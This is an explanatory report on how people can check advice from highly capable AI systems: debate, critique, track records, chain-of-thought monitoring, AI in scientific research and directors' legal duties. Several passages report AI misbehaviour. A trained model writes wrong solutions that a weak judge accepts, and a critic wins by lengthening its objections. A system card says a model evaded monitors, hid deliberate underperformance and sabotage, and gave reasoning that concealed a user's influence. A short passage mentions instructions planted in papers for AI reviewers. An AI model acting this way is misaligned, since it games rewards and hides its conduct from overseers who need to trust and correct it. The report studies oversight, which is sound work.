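One way to check advice is to have a second AI system argue against it, since an opponent has a reason to mention what the adviser left out. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge, who picks a winner. Each system sees the other's arguments and can reply. If developers reward the winner in training, the systems should learn to avoid claims that an opponent can easily refute. The method works only if lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

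The first experiments, in 2022, used short debates and found no improvement in judges' accuracy, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Results improved when the debaters had information the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered difficult questions about a story they could not read. Human debaters who had read it argued for a right and a wrong answer, and could reveal short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than a single adviser.

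Newer models soon did better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. When the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate with debate and less accurate with a single adviser. If that pattern continued, debate would become more useful as advisers became more persuasive.

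There is reason to doubt that debate will help people check a superintelligent adviser. In both experiments, the debaters' advantage was that they had read a text the judge had not, and the judge could trust their quotations from it. Carro and colleagues note that without such an advantage, debate has not consistently beaten letting judges answer directly. The early results therefore apply best to an adviser that has read a million documents, any of which the client can look up. A superintelligent adviser would also reason better than its client, and quotations can't make up for that difference.

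Carro and colleagues tested a situation closer to this in several experiments with 507 people, on scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and neither side had a hidden text. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

| Experiment | Judges' accuracy without help | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
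| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Near 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues, AI debaters | 51% (one adviser) and 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

The improvement from 41% to 58% is unlikely to be chance, but 58% is not far above a coin toss. The group that saw debates also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages imply about 90 people in that group and 80 in the other, too few to show that their final scores really differed. In all three experiments, the single adviser argued for a false answer half the time. This makes the comparison harsh on the single adviser, because a commercial adviser would presumably be right more often.

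People's existing beliefs seem to affect how much debate helps them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared 448 debates with 448 single-adviser sessions on claims about COVID-19. Debate led to more accurate judgements overall, but the gains were mostly among people who already accepted the scientific consensus. A board that already strongly favours an acquisition might get less from a debate than a neutral board would.

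### How a judge can go wrong

Each side in a debate can expose the other's bad arguments, but it can also mislead the judge with its own. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had told one side to use a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. Only 30% of judges could identify the side that used the trick.

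The researchers kept only debates in which the trick changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the 8.6-point figure may be higher than it would be in ordinary debates. But a superintelligent debater might find tricks that work better on a particular director.

Judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). A company could deal with this fairly easily by having each side speak first for half the judges. Judges who based their verdicts on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, although the judges who relied on physical evidence may just have been more careful.

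Several judges can do better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of small groups, giving more weight to confident members, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further, unlike in the Nvidia experiment, where executives who talked to each other improved their forecasts. Higher confidence also went with higher accuracy. Verdicts given with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about 28% of all verdicts.

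Using a cheaper AI model as the judge would save the directors' time, but the results vary from model to model. In the same research, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the order of the answers had less effect on more accurate AI judges, but still had some. Panels of copies of one model helped less than their size suggested, because the copies made highly correlated errors.

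### Critique by a second model

In a debate, someone has to defend each answer, including answers that no competent system would choose. A simpler method is for one model to recommend an answer and a second model, the critic, to say whether it agrees and why. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this method on programming problems and visual puzzles, with a weaker AI model as the judge. The judge saw the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden text to reveal.

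In three of five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. The critic made no detectable difference in the other two pairs.

Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps under two conditions. It must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check its objections. In the unsuccessful pairs, neither condition was met. The judges merely summarised what the critic said, and checked the answer much less often than they had without a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a board could easily make the same mistake by assuming that a second model had checked the first one's advice.

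Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so a client could get most of the benefit from a single critique. The client could ask the critic for its most serious objection and the page or figure that supports it, then have someone check that page or figure. If the critic agrees with the adviser, that is weak evidence that the advice is right, because the two may share the same mistakes, as competing models often do.

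A model can also learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic was added, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

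When the researchers let the critic write without a length limit, its objections grew longer and it won almost every round, whether or not the solution was wrong. They then limited it to 150 words or fewer, which stopped this but left less room for useful detail. They expect that debate training without such limits will probably teach models to exploit the judge.

Two systems could also cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that judges became 12.9% more accurate on average when AI consultants tried to resolve their disagreement rather than win. Cooperation seems sensible if both systems are honest but fallible. It would protect less against a dishonest system, since neither has an incentive to expose the other.

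None of these experiments involved an adviser far beyond human ability. Elasky and colleagues cite a study by Engels and others of four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system, but every method worked less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Can a weak supervisor train a stronger adviser?

Suppliers have a similar problem when they train an adviser to be better than the people who grade it. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's answers and becomes more accurate than the supervisor.

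Suppose a credit officer trains a model by labelling 10,000 old loan applications as good or bad risks, and gets a fifth wrong. If her mistakes are random, they form no pattern for the model to learn. The pattern that best fits her labels is the real difference between good and bad borrowers, which a strong model may already have learned in earlier training. Her labels then mainly determine which part of that earlier learning the model uses. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this kind for a simplified network. It leaves open whether the model's judgement stays good on tasks the supervisor did not teach, and it does not cover the much deeper networks behind language models.

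The officer's mistakes might not be random. If she underrates every restaurant, a strong model may learn her prejudice as readily as the truth. People's errors about strategy probably follow many such patterns, including overconfidence and a preference for whatever worked last time. A model can also learn to exploit its judge's consistent errors, as Kenton and colleagues' model did.

Researchers usually study weak-to-strong generalisation by having a small model stand in for the human supervisor, on questions whose answers they know. Nobody has shown that it works when people supervise a superintelligence. Even if it does, it would only make good advice more likely, and a board would still have no way to tell whether a particular recommendation was bad.

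### Judging an adviser by its record

People can judge a weather forecaster without knowing meteorology, by counting how often it rains when she gives a 70% chance of rain. A client could ask its adviser for probabilities and score them the same way. A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

One such rule gives the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability assigned to what actually happened. Michael and colleagues used it to score their judges, with a small deduction for each extra round. A perfect forecast scores 0, and all others score less. Suppose the adviser believes an acquisition has a 70% chance of meeting its targets. If it reports 70%, its expected score is

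0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 = −0.88.

If the adviser exaggerates and reports 90%, its expected score is −1.10, which is worse than the −1.00 it would get for reporting 50%. The lower score discourages exaggeration only if the adviser's goal is to score well. An adviser whose goal is for the acquisition to go ahead might report 90% anyway.

The larger difficulty is the number of decisions. Suppose the client wants to know whether its adviser is right 60% of the time or only 50%, as a coin would be. It uses a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of resolved decisions it needs is

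((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1)² ≈ 194.

At ten decisions a year, this would take 19 years. The supplier would probably replace the model many times in that period, so the record would cover many different advisers.

| The adviser is right | The client compares it with | Decisions needed | Years, at ten a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 50% | About 20 | 2 |
| 70% | 50% | 47 | 5 |
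| 60% | 50% | 194 | 19 |
| 65% | Executives known to be right 60% of the time | 742 | 74 |

The last row is closest to what most companies would want to know, but they have no realistic chance of finding it out this way. The first row suggests that a greatly superior adviser might prove itself quickly, but only if the results are predictable enough. If acquisitions depend so much on luck that nobody could predict more than 60% of the outcomes correctly, a superintelligence would also be right 60% of the time, and it would take 19 years to distinguish its predictions from coin flips.

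### What small forecasts can add

An adviser can make many forecasts whose outcomes are soon known, such as whether a shipment will arrive by Friday or an applicant will accept a job. If it made 20 a week, the client would have 194 results within ten weeks. After 1,000 forecasts, the client could probably distinguish an adviser with about 54% accuracy from a coin toss. The client should choose the questions, because an adviser that chose its own could build an excellent record on easy ones.

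The carmaker could also ask for short-term forecasts about the purchase itself. Before the vote, the adviser might state the probabilities that the battery supplier's largest customer will renew its contract within six months and that fewer than 10% of the engineers will leave. If both forecasts are badly wrong, the directors will have an early warning that the adviser misunderstood the business, perhaps in time to change course.

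A good record on small forecasts may still be weak evidence of good advice on large decisions. Unlike shipments, which have thousands of precedents, a merger between two particular companies has none. Strategy also requires choosing goals and thinking of options, as well as predicting events. Bengio and colleagues warned that a system with its own goals might behave well until the stakes were high enough.

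The small forecasts may also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because one surprise can make many of them wrong at once. If the errors in 200 forecasts for the same quarter have a correlation of only 0.05, the forecasts provide about as much evidence as 18 independent ones. An adviser with a superb record over three calm years could still be untested in a recession.

### Can the adviser's stated reasoning serve as evidence?

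Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A client could check this text for a bad assumption or an improper motive, but it can leave out what actually determined the answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the reasoning of Astra, the company's most capable widely released model, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one kind of test, researchers changed something in a question and asked a second model to work out from the reasoning whether the change had affected the answer. Across all the tests, Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's at most lengths, though the gap narrowed when the reasoning was longer. Astra often wrote little, and sometimes nothing, before answering.

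Some of the problem remained in longer reasoning. When health questions included a patient's opinion, it shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's. An adviser with the same fault could let a chief executive's preference decide its recommendation and then present a page of apparently neutral analysis. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that most of GPT-5.2's wrong answers did not acknowledge the influence of the user's preferences.

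OpenAI also tested whether models could control what they wrote in their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. When the researchers told Astra to think about anything except the question, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer, so the written reasoning showed nothing about how it reached that answer.

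When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test and hide that it was doing so, it could evade even monitors designed to catch this, and it could sometimes hide sabotage too. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise respected safety limits more often than Sol. But OpenAI also saw some cases in which Astra tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew about the monitoring.

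Most reassuringly, OpenAI found no sign of Astra hiding the reasoning it needed for a hard task inside unrelated text. If a model can't do a task without writing down the steps, those steps should still be visible. For now, a long financial analysis is probably better evidence of how the model reached its conclusion than a quick recommendation. This protection would weaken as models learned to do harder tasks without writing anything down, and OpenAI found that Astra's greater control over its reasoning came with an increase in that ability. A superintelligent adviser might be able to answer most of a board's questions without writing down its reasoning.

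In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. One alternative it is studying is to monitor activity inside the network, but a client could do that only with the supplier's help.

The design of future models could make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network repeatedly so that the model can do more computation before it writes anything. OpenAI is confident that this design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried mainly about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry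 standard.

A client can still check claims in the reasoning. If it includes a claim that a lease ends in March, someone can read the lease. The client can also run a simple version of OpenAI's test by asking the same question in two separate sessions and including the chief executive's preference in only one. If the recommendation regularly changes with the preference, but the preference never appears in the reasoning, the reasoning is a poor guide to that adviser's motives.

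### Which method suits which advice?

The methods differ most in what they require of the adviser.

| Method | Advice it suits | What it assumes about honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Direct check | Proofs, reconciled accounts, software with good tests | Nothing, if the check covers everything that matters |
| Splitting into claims | Purchases and contracts that depend on facts someone can look up | The adviser has not left out a decisive fact |
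| Debate | A choice between two clear options | Either side may be dishonest, but they must not collude, and the judge must recognise a good rebuttal |
| Critique | A single recommendation with errors that someone can point to | The critic is not helping the adviser to mislead the client |
| Weak-to-strong training | Tasks the supplier's graders understand only roughly | The model learns to give its best answer instead of the one its graders would approve |
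| Track record | Frequent forecasts with clear results | The adviser behaves the same way when the stakes are high |
| Stated reasoning | Long analyses the model can't do without writing out the steps | The text reflects what produced the answer |

Direct checks are the method most likely to remain reliable when the adviser is superintelligent, because multiplying 83 by 97 to check a proposed pair of factors is no harder when a more capable system proposes them. Reading the adviser's stated reasoning is probably the least likely to remain reliable. Debate is the hardest to predict, because a stronger opponent would find more of the adviser's errors but might also be better at misleading the judge.

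The carmaker could combine several of these methods before buying the battery supplier. Its staff could check the facts the price depends on, a second model could look for the most serious omission, and a few directors who took no part in the negotiations could judge a debate separately and then vote. This would cost little compared with the price of the company, and it would probably catch an ordinary mistake.

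For the ten-year strategy, the same steps would test the facts and the short-term predictions but not the judgement that connects them to a conclusion. The directors would have to decide how much to risk on that judgement. If building one battery factory now and deciding on the others in three years would work almost as well, they could follow the advice without trusting all of it at once.

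## What changes when the client is a research institution?

The carmaker would never see how the strategy it rejected would have turned out. A research institution is better off in one respect, because other specialists have good reason to look for mistakes in its published results. But they can only examine studies that exist, so if an adviser steers a laboratory away from a more important question, no published paper will reveal the error.

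Suppose a university's microbiology department consults an AI adviser at every stage of its work on antibiotic resistance, from choosing a question to dividing up its grant money. The table shows who could catch a bad recommendation at each stage. The times are rough guesses.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Who could catch it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Someone has already answered it | A specialist who knows the literature | Days |
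| Choosing a question | A better question existed | Perhaps nobody | Decades, or never |
| Designing a study | There are too few samples to show anything | A statistician or an experienced colleague | Before the work starts, if anyone asks |
| Interpreting results | The data do not support the conclusion | Anyone with the data, or a laboratory that repeats the experiment | Months or years |
| Reviewing a paper | The journal accepts a flawed paper | The editor, then readers | Weeks, or years after publication |
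| Allocating funds | The funder rejects the best proposal | The funder, if it also backs some proposals its adviser disliked | Years, or never |

### Who decides where researchers already use AI?

AI developers use their own systems for research more heavily than most institutions do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements, and an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, so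 the system is closer to an assistant than to an adviser.

*Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on a model built for scientific and engineering work, analyses 769 records of tasks that 56 participants carried out while building the model. People made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope and in 85.5% of decisions about methods. The most common pattern for methods, at 55.4%, was that the AI proposed an option and a person selected it.

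These percentages measure formal authority, but the participants' real authority may have been shrinking. Over four weeks, the typical number of actions an agent took for each human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5. A researcher who had time to inspect ten actions per prompt would have seen nearly all of them at the start and about a third at the end. *Atria Dawn* argues that the rise does not mean the agents became more autonomous, since each human judgement simply led to more work. But it concedes that one person can no longer closely inspect the work behind each decision, and warns that people may become "reviewers who can only say 'yes'".

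The records are the developers' own recollections, and people may overstate how much they decided. The developers also rated a third of the completed AI-assisted tasks as impossible for them without AI. People chose the final goal in 95% of those tasks, but they were probably less able to judge the work than if they could have done it themselves. With a superintelligent adviser, most tasks might be ones that people could not do without AI.

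### Choosing a question

People can quickly notice when an adviser recommends a problem someone has already solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, objected at once. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that "open" on his site means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which was useful but not a discovery.

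It is hard to notice when everyone is neglecting a good question. The best evidence that AI might make this neglect worse is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026) by Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans, a study of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders more than a year earlier. But the topics of AI-assisted research were about 4.6% less widely spread, by the study's measure, and later papers that built on this research engaged with one another 22% less. Hao and colleagues think AI draws researchers towards fields that already have plenty of data.

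The study is observational, so ambitious scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI. Most of the AI it covers analysed data rather than recommending topics. An adviser that did recommend topics could narrow research more directly, or widen it by pointing out gaps that no individual had noticed.

A laboratory that follows good advice can still leave its field worse off. Suppose ten laboratories are looking for a new antibiotic, and each independently picks an approach with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Then an adviser finds an approach with a 30% chance and recommends it to all ten. Each laboratory triples its own chance, but if the approach fails for one it fails for all, so the field's chance falls to 30%. The ten laboratories would at least check each other's results. A single laboratory has little reason to volunteer for a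 different approach, but a funder that can see all ten plans could ask some laboratories to try one.

A client also needs to know about an adviser's failures to judge whether it chooses questions well. OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 mathematical problems and in October 2026 published results on 372 groups of them, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, so the model may have solved other problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model could not solve. Other mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI could have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or ran against expert opinion. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*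 (2026) reports that they suspect the model posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If they are right, the model has already begun to choose what mathematicians work on.

### Designing a study

A good question is still wasted if the study cannot answer it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could carry out a whole study by itself. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of computing credit to answer each question, plus further credit for experiments. The human researchers who wrote the two papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

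The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and would have rejected both. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small datasets that they had assembled by hand or generated. They presented these weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half of their computing credit unspent.

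The main difficulty was correcting the problems, not detecting them. The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. Across dozens of revisions, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have changed the experiments.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but both companies have since released stronger models. The difficulty of finding qualified judges is more likely to last. These graders could assess the work in detail because they had already answered the question. A department that asks a superintelligent adviser about something new will have nobody who has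 already answered it.

### Interpreting results: the 722 manuscripts

Mathematics should be the easiest field in which to check a superior researcher, because a computer can test a formal proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by its unreleased model. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company also released versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs.

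OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements and assumptions. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats the company's statement that an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the error.

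Three of the 722 manuscripts, about 0.4%, have been withdrawn, but the error rate is unknown because nobody has carefully checked most of the others. By late November about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean version. OpenAI published only ten results in August, and each came with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). The model's output has evidently grown faster than OpenAI's checking.

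Even a result that passes the computer's check can mislead its readers. In September the same model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the solution took about 88 hours, plus 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof. Four weeks later Anders Hansen, a Cambridge mathematician, and his colleagues found that the written paper and its Lean code do not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does describe a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The computer had checked only the code, so only a person who understood both documents could see the mismatch.

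OpenAI has handled some later results differently. Three complexity theorists, two of whom helped formulate the exponential time hypothesis in 1999, are examining the model's claimed disproof of it, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI is withholding a 1,147-page proof about the foundations of quantum physics until a committee of five physicists is convinced that it is correct. Such arrangements provide expert scrutiny, but they depend on a few specialists with time to spare, and a superintelligent adviser could produce thousands of pages while they read one proof.

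Most research institutions would find the adviser's claims harder to check than the mathematicians would. If the adviser tells the microbiology department that a particular gene causes resistance, no program can confirm it. Another laboratory has to grow the bacteria, and if the experiment fails, it may be hard to tell whether the claim was wrong or the second laboratory made a mistake.

### Illusions of understanding

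Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett, in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), argue that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They describe four roles that scientists imagine for AI: reading the literature and suggesting hypotheses, standing in for human participants, analysing datasets too large for people to handle, and judging papers and proposals. Each role is meant to overcome some human limit, such as bias or lack of time, which makes the systems tempting to trust.

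Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett expect reliance on AI to create three illusions. Scientists may think they understand something because the AI can predict or explain it. They may believe they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test. They may also think the AI has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and its makers' choices. If many scientists rely on the same tools, few will be left who work differently and could notice what the tools miss.

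There are good objections to the idea that scientists must understand an AI's work before they use it. John Hardwig pointed out in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that scientists already rely on work they cannot check. He described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced all of it. Eamon Duede, in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), argues that scientists can use a model they don't understand to find promising ideas, as long as they justify those ideas by other means. People can also benefit from a discovery before anyone understands it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed how it works.

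Duede's reply works well for a suggested antibiotic, which the department can test on bacteria. It is weaker where the adviser also designs and interprets the test, because the other justification for the suggestion then comes from the adviser too. In the physics paper Hardwig discusses, at least one author understood each part, but an AI-generated paper may have parts that no author understands. According to Infobae, Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

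Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Michael Douglas of Harvard thinks the release began a new era for mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) denies that it advances the subject at all, and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and return to a science centred on human understanding. An engineer could still use a theorem that nobody understands, but it gives a mathematician little help in deciding what to ask next.

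Messeri and Crockett argue their case without measuring anyone's understanding. A client could measure it with little effort by asking its researchers to predict the result of a new experiment before the adviser does. If reading the adviser's explanation hasn't improved their predictions, they probably haven't understood it. A superintelligent adviser might also teach very well, which would reduce the problem, but an explanation that feels clear would then be even weaker evidence of understanding.

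### Reviewing papers and allocating funds

Peer review, in which specialists judge a paper before publication, was unreliable before AI. In experiments that Kirgis and colleagues describe, NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. An AI reviewer that performed no worse might save a lot of work. But every journal that used the same model would share its blind spots, and authors could learn to exploit them. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that instructions written for AI reviewers have already appeared in published papers.

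An editor can compare an AI review with a human one in an afternoon, but a funder has to wait years for results and gets none from the proposals it rejected. Suppose a foundation funds the 100 proposals that its adviser ranks highest each year, and 30 of them lead to something important. The rejected proposals might have done just as well. The foundation could find out by also funding ten randomly chosen rejected proposals each year. If only 10% of those succeeded, it would need roughly four years of grants to have a good chance of detecting the difference, plus the time the projects take. There is some precedent for random selection, since some funders, including the British Academy, already use lotteries to choose among good applications.

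### Who gets the credit, and who takes the blame?

Suppose the microbiology department spends years studying a group of enzymes and shares its unpublished findings with its AI adviser. The supplier then announces that its system has discovered how the enzymes work. The department and the supplier could both have a fair claim to the discovery, because the adviser may have taken a step the researchers had not, and the unpublished findings may have made that step possible. Dividing the credit fairly would require knowing what the department had told the adviser and when.

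Responsibility would be unclear for the same reason. If the result proved wrong, the department could say it had not made the announcement, and the supplier could say the underlying data were not its own.

Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies, according to Infobae. Whoever is right, a research institution that consults an AI adviser tells the supplier what it is working on before it publishes, and the supplier may be competing for the same discovery. A much stronger adviser would make this conflict worse, because it might need only one unpublished idea to finish the work first.

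People who check AI results also want credit for that work. The complexity theorists examining OpenAI's claimed disproof have asked their colleagues to discuss how to recognise it, who should see results early and how to disclose conflicts of interest. If institutions reward only discovery, few researchers will spend a year verifying an AI's result.

### What the rules require

Mathematicians traditionally expect authors to understand a paper's argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it, according to AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). AGMAI is an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which OpenAI consulted before its October release. The group asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. OpenAI went ahead, and did not publish the prompts that the group's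 guidelines called for, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. AGMAI has no power to make a company's decisions and says that the company remains responsible for them.

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Since 2023 the recommendations have excluded AI systems from authorship, because a system cannot take responsibility for a paper's accuracy. Authors must disclose how they used AI, and the disclosure belongs in the methods section if AI helped to collect or analyse data. Reviewers must not upload a manuscript to a system that might not keep it confidential.

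Funders have concentrated on applications and their review. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has barred its reviewers from using generative AI to assess applications since 2023. In a July 2025 notice, it limited each lead researcher to six applications a year and said it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' original ideas. The rule on original ideas comes close to covering advice on what to study, but it is unclear how the NIH would treat a researcher who took an idea from an AI adviser and wrote every word of the application herself, or how it would find out where the idea came from.

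The European Commission's guidelines on generative AI in research, updated in April 2025, address such advice more directly. They recommend that researchers disclose substantial uses of AI, which may include identifying research gaps, formulating aims and developing hypotheses. They also recommend that universities train staff and monitor the use of these systems. But the guidelines are not binding. If a department asked its adviser what to study, then ran the experiments and wrote the paper without AI, it might have nothing to report under the journals' rules, even though the adviser had influenced the choice of topic, which is the choice outsiders are least able to check.

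## Who answers in law for a decision made on AI advice?

Company law, like the medical journals' rules on authorship, holds people responsible, not the AI. Directors who approve a bad acquisition on an AI's advice must answer for it, but courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, seldom order directors to pay for honest mistakes. AI suppliers also use contracts to limit what clients can recover from them, so shareholders will probably bear nearly all of the loss. The law is stricter when the advice is about a person, such as a job applicant.

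### What directors must do before they decide

Directors owe their company a duty of loyalty, which means putting its interests before their own, and a duty of care, which means informing themselves properly before they decide. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* normally places a corporation's business "under the direction of a board of directors", so the board cannot simply leave its decisions to an adviser.

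The business judgment rule protects directors whose decisions turn out badly. *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025) reports that most jurisdictions have this rule or an equivalent. A court presumes that the directors acted in good faith, and a shareholder who sues them has to overcome that presumption. According to the State of Delaware's guide to company law, the state's courts intervene only if directors have "drastically departed" from what a careful director would do.

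*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) is the classic example of a board that failed this test. The directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, agreed to sell it for $55 a share after a two-hour meeting. They relied on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and had no written valuation. The offer was well above the market price, but the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent in how they reached their decision. Delaware then let companies adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones.

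The carmaker discussed earlier might buy a battery supplier on its adviser's recommendation and lose $300 million. If the directors had spent an afternoon questioning the adviser and recorded their reasons, a Delaware court would probably protect them. They might still have understood very little, because questioning an adviser can produce more arguments for its conclusion, as the BCG consultants found. A record of the directors' questions is therefore good evidence that they made an effort, but weaker evidence that they understood the decision.

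### Why Delaware's rule on experts fits AI badly

Directors cannot check everything themselves, so section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects them when they rely on others in good faith. Delaware has offered this protection for more than six decades, as Uebler (2010) notes. It covers reliance on the company's records and on information from its officers, employees and board committees. It also covers reliance on any other person the company selected with reasonable care, on matters the director reasonably believes are within that person's expert competence.

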